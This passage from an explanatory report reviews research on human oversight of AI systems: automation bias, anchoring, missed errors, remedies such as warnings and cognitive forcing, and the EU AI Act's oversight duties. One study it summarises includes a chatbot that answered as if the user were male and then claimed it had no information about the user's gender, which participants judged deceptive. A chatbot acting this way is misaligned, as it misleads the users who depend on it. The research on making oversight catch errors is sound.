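It is also doubtful that the analogies made the figure easier to understand. The researchers asked people only how well they felt they understood the system, and the group with analogies gave no higher ratings than the others. Within that group, people who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding at about 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 for those who knew it least. Some people's opinions of the subject affected how they reacted to the analogy. One participant, who thought weather forecasts were usually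 wrong, found it ironic that one was used to illustrate 75% accuracy.

In a second study, 248 people each saw all three analogies, each with a different set of four loans. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but they relied on the AI about equally with all three analogies. This suggests that a more familiar analogy would not have changed the result of the first experiment. But everyone saw analogies, so the study can't show whether an analogy is better than none.

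He and colleagues suggest that people relied too little on the AI because they overrated their own ability. Participants in the first study did worse by trusting themselves than they would have by accepting every verdict, which would have got 70% right. The explanation also fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that people followed a model more after learning that it had outscored them. But He and colleagues present overconfidence only as a plausible cause, and they never asked participants how well they thought they were doing. Participants might have doubted the 75% figure, or felt that the decision ought to be their own.

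Overconfidence also explains only part of the result, because about half of the participants' mistakes came from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. Based on the published figures, their final answers matched roughly four in five of the AI's wrong verdicts but only two in three of its right ones. The choice of loans may explain this. In a pilot study, 20 people without AI advice got only 43% right, which is worse than chance. First impressions of these loans were wrong so often that they would frequently have matched the AI's errors. Researchers could test overconfidence directly by asking people to predict their own scores, then checking whether those who overrate themselves most are the least willing to take good advice.

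These experiments mostly measured either how well people understood a figure or how well they acted on it, which are separate skills. Shen and colleagues tested whether people could read the table but did not ask them to decide anything, while He and colleagues recorded decisions but did not test understanding. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues came closest to testing both. Their participants first found the thresholds that produced the most or fewest errors of each kind, then chose thresholds for uses such as detecting cancer cells. The second task used the same data and reasoning, but people found it harder and spent considerable effort working out what a "false positive" would be in each case.

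Good decisions also depend on facts that displays of error rates don't contain. A claims handler who understands that 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent still needs to know what an investigation costs and how much a fraudulent claim is worth. If it costs €200 to investigate a claim, checking all 585 costs €117,000, or €1,300 for each fraud found. The checks pay for themselves if the average fraudulent claim is worth more than €1,300.

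## Automation bias: why overseers miss errors in single outputs

A claims handler who knows that only 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent still has to read each file to find those 90, and be willing to disagree with the detector. Automation bias leads people to accept the system's output without checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by refusing an honest claim because the detector flagged it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a handler pays a fraudulent claim that the detector did not flag.

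Errors of omission take a lot of work to prevent. The detector leaves 9,415 claims unflagged, and ten of them are fraudulent. At five minutes a claim, reading all the unflagged claims would take about 785 hours, or 78 hours for each fraud found. Few insurers would pay for that, so most of these frauds will get through however alert the handlers are.

Most experiments measure only errors of commission, because it is easy to show people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely.

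### Too little checking, or the wrong checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of omission in people supervising AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents' work contained a planted defect that set off no warning. In one task, a charge followed by an equal refund should have left a balance of zero but didn't, as anyone who tested that combination would have seen.

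| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Work contained a hidden defect | 71 |
| Person examined a risk related to what the task required | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

Overseers detected 30 of the AI's 71 errors, a catch rate of 42%. People did some extra evaluation in more than nine in ten attempts in the first round, so laziness doesn't explain the misses well. The largest loss came at the next step, where 31 of the 71 attempts included no check on a risk that came from the task's own requirements. Telling these people to check the work would have helped little unless they also knew what to check.

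Effort does fall in some conditions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI made a confident prediction. This leaves more time for doubtful cases and is sensible if the confidence scores are accurate, but it also means people give confident errors the least scrutiny.

Expectations about the error rate can have the same effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers that worked from a prompt and were apparently AI models. Reviewers told the true error rate, 30%, looked something up in all 40 of their reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. Reviewers told the rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of their 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the 40. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so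 the failures came entirely from too little checking. Human overseers may be less reliable even when they do check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a check exposed the defect in 35 attempts, and in five of those the person did not realise what the evidence meant.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An overseer who starts from the AI's answer may adjust it too little, even after looking carefully at the case.

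Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. For each of 20 tissue images, the experts estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

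A standard measure of how far advice moves someone is:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert ends at 29%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 9/20, or 0.45. That is close to what happened on average. In a statistical model of all 560 assisted estimates, the weight was 0.55 on the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

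Moving halfway towards advice is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as you are. It becomes a bias when people give similar weight to bad advice. The AI's poor estimates influenced the experts less than its better ones did, but still influenced them.

A shift from 20% to 29% can matter a great deal because one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If 20% was right, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

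The study's published automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 divided by all 560 assisted estimates. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of correct judgments that the AI overturned, or the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted. Both shares would be higher because their denominators are smaller.

With the AI, the experts' estimates were on average about 12 percentage points from the truth, compared with about 14 when they worked alone. A hospital that measured only this distance would not notice that switching to the AI's side of the threshold had done more harm than good. Some of the 67 changes might have happened without the AI, though, because estimates vary from one occasion to the next and no group repeated the task without it.

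Time pressure did not make spoiled answers more common. There were 19 with the time limit and 19 without it, but they were off by an average of 28 points with the limit, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A trial in lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 assisted diagnoses, of which 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. Only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The low rate may reflect careful pathologists, or the AI may have seldom been wrong. In 81 other cases, the pathologist had already been wrong when working alone, and the final diagnosis matched the AI's error. An overseer's job includes catching those errors, even though the AI did not cause them.

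### Past success and rare errors

Each correct output gives an overseer some reason to trust the next one, but a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that is wrong 2% of the time will get 50 outputs in a row right 36% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q checks without an error before an organisation decides that the error rate is below q and stops reviewing. By that rule, 140 checks without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 2.1%.

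The handler also has to actually check the verdicts. A handler who accepts 140 verdicts without opening the files will remember all of them as successes, however many were wrong.

Errors may also be harder to see when they are rare, even for someone who is looking for them. Research on visual search has found that people miss a target more often when targets seldom appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Counting the Bandages* mentions the effect but did not test it, and there is little evidence that it applies to people overseeing AI. If it does, experiments overstate how well overseers catch errors, because participants usually see an AI that is wrong on a sixth to a half of cases, while a good system at work may be wrong on one in a hundred.

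A more accurate system could be safer even if its overseers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and its overseers catch 60%, so 200 get through. If an improved version makes 100 errors and the overseers catch only 30%, 70 get through. The danger grows if the system later deteriorates while its overseers still treat errors as rare.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether doctors notice such a decline. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the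 system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

These figures suggest that the physicians were better at catching individual errors than at concluding from them that the AI was failing. If the AI was wrong on every case in the last block, each correct answer meant overruling it, so the physicians did this more than half the time. Yet only one in eight reported that it was failing.

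The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves before they can use the AI's answer. One group formed a view before seeing the AI's classification. This did not improve performance, and in the last block the group scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 participants, this gap could be due to chance, so the trial provides stronger evidence that the procedure has no large benefit than that it does harm. Forming an answer first also helps only if people can tell whether their answer or the AI's is right.

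Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, though doctors would have more time to discover it from patients' outcomes.

### How an average hides missed errors

Help from an AI can reduce the number of errors people catch while barely changing their overall accuracy. The clearest figures come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research with co-authors at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which statements about a culture were true.

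Three people answered each question alone, and three answered it with each of two assistants. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three. One assistant, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other, based on Gemini 3 Flash, broke the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. For every 1,000 questions, the published percentages imply these numbers of correct human answers:

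| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gave 48 more correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and 56 fewer on questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

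The gains do little for oversight because they come from questions that Sonnet would have got right without help. An overseer adds value only when the AI is wrong. With the Gemini assistant, accuracy in those cases fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the assistant had improved oversight.

The 36.7% figure is how often people working alone got a question right when Sonnet got it wrong. It is only loosely a catch rate, because they never saw Sonnet's answer. The comparison is also observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. They also took the AI's errors from separate runs of the models, which could search the web on two of the eight question sets while the assistants could not. Still, the drop was large with both assistants,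 and it also appeared when the researchers scored individuals instead of groups of three.

The list people saw often included the right answer. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the reasons it gave probably swayed them.

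Shi and colleagues describe one such case, which they chose because the effect was especially strong. A chatbot answered a question about a user's risk of eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the chatbot had told the truth, and the reason given for it sounded definite, while the reason for the correct answer began "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw these suggestions chose the wrong answer.

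The Gemini assistant failed in a different way, by leaving people little to do. On the culture questions, it filled in 96% of the parts, so users mostly reviewed its answers.

Some of the lost corrections involved safety. People working alone failed to reject about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans for the household robot. The figure was 19% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15% with Gemini's help. People with AI help also accepted safe plans more reliably, which again made the average look better.

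### Laypeople and doctors

Expertise should protect people from wrong advice, since an expert has something to compare it with. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both laypeople and doctors, using different tasks. The 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four displays, and accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

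| Shown with the AI's verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the highest overall accuracy, but it also led people to accept the most errors. Its average was highest because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right on more than 61% of images. This trade-off may be acceptable for a harmless mole, but a higher average does not help someone whose melanoma the AI has wrongly called harmless.

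The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in an image without a list of options. The AI improved their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the experienced physicians as resilient to its errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use its explanation to form an opinion.

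That account is plausible, but the experiment does not fully establish it. When the physicians worked alone, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers for a wrong AI to overturn. The laypeople started at about 70%, so they had many more. Xu and colleagues warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

In both groups, including the physicians, seeing the AI's suggestion before making a decision led to worse results when the AI was wrong. The opposite happened in the last block of the heart-sound trial. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, says that the effect of persuasive explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

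### The effect of the AI label

In most of these experiments, people saw both the AI's answer and its reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they trusted the source or found the argument convincing. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the label on a score. Teachers reviewed a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score that they believed came from either an AI or a person. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In one version, the work was worth eight points and carried a score of five, and everything the teachers needed to spot the mistake was on the screen.

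The teachers could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from a fair one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh score one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's 1.22 points too low. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

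The result for lenient scores suggests that teachers do not defer to everything labelled AI. They may see AI as strict but fair, which would make a harsh score more believable, but the experiment does not show why the label mattered.

### When people rely too little

Overseers also reject good advice, especially when they have already reached a conclusion. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. They misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks reassuring, and these errors persisted even when the AI's output indicated the right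 diagnosis.

How much an AI influences decisions depends on the task as well as the profession. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four studies. The AI influenced decisions most for X-rays. For MRI scans, practitioners tended to stick to their first judgment, which undermined the AI's potential benefit.

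Overconfidence is one likely reason people underuse AI advice. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how reliable their own judgment was. In a study of advice about loans, He and colleagues suspected that people ignored good advice for the same reason, but they did not measure overconfidence.

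People can give an AI's advice too little weight and still check less because of it. The fact-checkers underweighted the AI's predictions, yet they made less effort when those predictions were confident. Someone who does this skims the evidence because the prediction is confident, then trusts their own quick impression over the AI's advice. Warning them to trust the AI less might restore some of the effort, but it could also lead them to reject even more good advice.

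## Warnings, independent first judgments and training

Making people more sceptical to reduce over-reliance can do more harm than good if that is all a remedy does. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts and 80 are right. If a remedy leads a handler to reject an extra 20 at random, she will on average reject 16 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones. Her decisions improve only if she gets better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

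Many changes meant to improve people's judgment of AI advice don't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much detail people saw in an AI's advice and whether the advice came with an explanation. The AI was right 75% of the time. These differences changed how often people agreed with the AI, but hardly changed how well they could tell when it was right.

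### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments at the universities of La Rioja and Deusto in Spain. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 samples, an AI's label appeared above each picture. The label was wrong for ten samples, all with the same narrow majority. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake.

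In the first experiment, each of 175 students read one of three versions of the instructions, which said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, said that 80% were correct, or didn't mention accuracy. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online, and used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives people's error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

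| Experiment | What people read | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Once it was off, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while people who had used the AI without the warning still made more errors than those who had never had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected later judgments, but the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly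 from each other, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

The first experiment is also less decisive than the paper suggests. On average, stating the error rate worked better than stating the accuracy, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers took account of which colour stood for disease, they found no significant difference among the three groups.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop people from copying them. Students who read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they copied the most errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes.

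People in that experiment did better without the AI. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI were wrong about 6% of the time and people without it about 3%, while the AI itself was wrong on 17%. A warning can limit the damage from such a system, but not using the system would work better.

The warnings did not make people reject more good advice in these experiments, but the participants hardly needed advice. On the harder task of recognising cities, Li and colleagues found that telling people about overconfident scores made them reject good advice along with bad. A warning takes only seconds to read, and a general one applies equally to every output. These experiments did not test a more specific warning, such as one naming the kind of claim the detector is weakest on.

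### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The heart-sound trial used a procedure called cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary and forcing displays of AI advice on 199 American crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing displays made people decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

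| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with forcing. People without the AI still did much better on these meals. Forcing also seems to have made people follow less of the AI's good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the published averages imply that, when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing.

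Users found the forcing displays more complex. People who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a buyer who picks the display users like best may get one that makes errors harder to catch. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's. Its experiments were modelled on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the rating first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners rated as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, however, so it does not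 measure how often officials accept a mistaken high one.

In the first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's rating contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. The first group had not yet seen the wrong rating, so the gap measures the harm the rating did and doesn't show that judging first protects anyone.

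It is fairer to compare the groups after the first group had seen the rating and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43.2% of them were then right, against 34.2% of the people who saw the rating first, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright. The AI mostly made people unsure, since the published counts imply that 67 of the 150 chose "medium".

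Other results are just as mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial release, in which people were most accurate when they judged first and then revised their answer. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing procedures did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first also did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

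Part of the explanation may be how well people can do the task alone. Suppose an AI is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The person's first judgment then says this much about whether the AI is wrong:

| Person's accuracy alone | Chance the AI is wrong if they agree | Chance the AI is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 65% | 9% | 25% |
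| 80% | 4% | 41% |
| 95% | 1% | 77% |

When someone is guessing, their disagreement with the AI is no sign that it has made a mistake. Writing down the guess first only gives them an answer to defend, and Mikhaylova and colleagues note that judging first can by itself make people rely too little on the AI. The people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues were close to guessing. For someone who is right 80% of the time, disagreement nearly triples the chance that the AI is wrong. That justifies a second look, although the AI is still more likely to be right.

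People who cannot do a task may still be able to check an answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the exact passage of a court ruling makes an answer far easier to check than a paragraph of legal reasoning does.

Judging first also takes time, and some workplaces cannot easily arrange it. If a handler receives only flagged claims, she knows the detector flagged each one before she opens the file. To hide this, the insurer would have to mix in unflagged claims. At five minutes a claim, adding one unflagged claim for each of the 585 flagged ones would double the reading time from about 49 hours to about 98.

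### Feedback and training

People could learn when an AI fails if they saw the right answers soon enough. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people who judged coloured dots learned within 50 trials to correct confidence scores that were too high or too low. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues gained much less from feedback. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They practised on five statements beforehand, answered questions about what the estimates meant, and saw the right answer after every judgment. They became faster and perhaps slightly more accurate after about 25 statements, but how well they used the estimates hardly changed.

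This may be because people judging the dots had only the AI's score to use, while the fact-checkers had their own knowledge and could search the web. The fact-checkers would also have needed many statements rated near 80% to find out whether that figure was right, since a single outcome is weak evidence.

Showing people the AI's mistakes early has a stronger effect, but this may work mainly by lowering their trust in it. Vicente and Matute describe studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less, and note that a bad first impression can also make people avoid a useful system. For this reason, they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their own experiments. Training that shows people spectacular failures but not how rare they are could therefore make them rely on the AI too little instead of too much. To improve judgment, training would have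 to teach people which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, such as scanned handwriting.

Training can also make people more willing to take advice. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an intervention in which people learned by observation, became less biased and took more advice. The research was on human advisers, so the result may not apply to AI.

It is unclear whether such gains last or carry over to other tasks. The typical fact-checker finished in 44 minutes, and the dot task involved only fifty judgments, so these experiments cannot show what people would remember a month later or do with another system. The effects of training in frequency formats can last for weeks, but that training teaches a calculation that never changes, whereas an AI's weak points may change with each update. The Deusto experiments do show that bad habits carry over. In the third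 one, people who had received no warning still made the AI's characteristic error 24% of the time after it was turned off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

### Choosing which cases people judge

Agarwal and colleagues start from how people respond to AI, then work out which cases to give them and what to show them. Testing every possible arrangement would take too long, so they estimate a single curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people classify correctly when a well-calibrated AI tells them the probability is x. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, if people's accuracy depends only on the stated probability, a designer needs no other information about their beliefs, biases or effort.

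An AI that picks the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If it gives a statement a 24% chance of being true, it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time. The designer should therefore leave a case to the AI whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise give it to a person. Three points on the curve from the first stage show the pattern:

| Probability shown that the statement is true | Accuracy from simply following it | People's accuracy |
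|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI only where it was unsure, between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, their overconfidence made them less accurate than the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

The curve also bends upwards throughout, so showing people the AI's precise estimates is at least as good as blurring or withholding them, for every case that goes to a person. Suppose half the statements have a 24% chance of being true and half have an 81% chance. People who see the separate estimates will be right about 76% of the time. If they see only the average, 52.5%, the curve predicts about 63%.

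The researchers then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new people:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's estimate for everything | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
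| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time, so people did improve on it. They did so by handling the uncertain cases, where the AI's estimates made no significant difference. Withholding the estimates in those cases saved a little time with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, withholding them could even improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40% and made decisions worse.

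This method works well for raising average accuracy, but relying on it to catch errors is risky. Among statements that the AI rates as 95% likely to be true, one in 20 is false, and nobody checks them. The risk is greater for groups of cases on which the AI is overconfident, such as paper claims. The main analysis also counts every error equally, although the method can use other goals.

An AI can also withhold advice to keep people willing to listen. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that stayed silent on two of them, and the other had an AI that always advised. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance of that advice was higher with the AI that sometimes stayed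 silent (53.3% against 38.2%). Among everyone else, it was lower (68.1% against 73.4%), though that difference could be due to chance.

All the advice was sound, so the experiment cannot show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. It also does not isolate the effect of silence, because where one AI stayed silent, the other recommended an alternative even to people whose choice was already good. That may have taught them to ignore its advice.

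### A second person in place of advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that one person and an AI judge each case separately, instead of the AI advising people. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI.

The researchers tested the idea by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On average, the vote was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. The results differed most when the first person disagreed with the AI:

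| After a disagreement | Person receives the AI's advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right, and the final answer agreed with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong, and the final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but often made the same mistake as the AI, probably because some cases are hard for both. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the vote was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17 less than people alone. The vote was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

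The vote also depends on people being able to do the task. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI alone 87%. If the people's errors and the AI's were independent, a vote would be right about 69% of the time. In three comparisons on these reviews, people who received advice with explanations did better than the vote.

The second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could limit the cost by having junior doctors judge first and asking a senior doctor only about disagreements. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the vote's gain over AI advice was largest for the weakest performers, at 8 points, and only 1.9 points for the strongest.

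Agarwal and colleagues save human time by giving up review of the AI's confident verdicts, while Berger and colleagues spend more of it so that at least one person agrees with every final decision. Neither paper compares the two arrangements. An insurer that wants the most correct decisions could reasonably try either, but one that employs handlers mainly to catch the detector's mistakes should be wary of both. The evidence for each remedy, including its costs, is as follows:

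| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or stated error rate | Lower in some experiments, with no clear effect in others | No change on an easy task, higher on a harder one | A few seconds |
| First judgment or other cognitive forcing | Lower for meals, no clear change for criminal cases | Probably somewhat higher | A 30-second wait, or a full judgment of every case |
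| Feedback and training | Lower when people learn to correct misleading scores | Little change among fact-checkers | Practice, plus the work of finding out the right answers |
| AI that sometimes stays silent | Unknown, because all the advice was sound | Lower among self-rated experts, possibly higher among others | Less advice to read |
| AI decides confident cases | Complete for those cases, since nobody reviews them | None for those cases | Less than half as much |
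| Second person settles disagreements | More of the AI's errors stand | Much lower | A second judgment in 22% to 49% of cases |

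## What the law asks of overseers, and how to test whether they catch errors

Organisations cannot always choose how much human review an AI system gets, because the law may require someone to oversee it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and AI in medical devices. The Act describes in some detail what overseers must be able to do, but does not require anyone to measure whether they catch the system's errors. The insurer's fraud detector may fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not fraud detection.

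### Duties in the AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop and sell AI systems, and on deployers, who use them at work.

| Subject | Who has the duty | What the Act requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Declare accuracy and its metrics in the instructions | A particular metric, or the base rate in the test |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Evidence that overseers catch errors |
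| Choice of overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | A measured catch rate |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Take measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Any specific level of knowledge |

Article 15 of the amended EU AI Act requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics", but does not specify which metrics are relevant. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must name known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe the test data. Where applicable, they must help deployers interpret the output.

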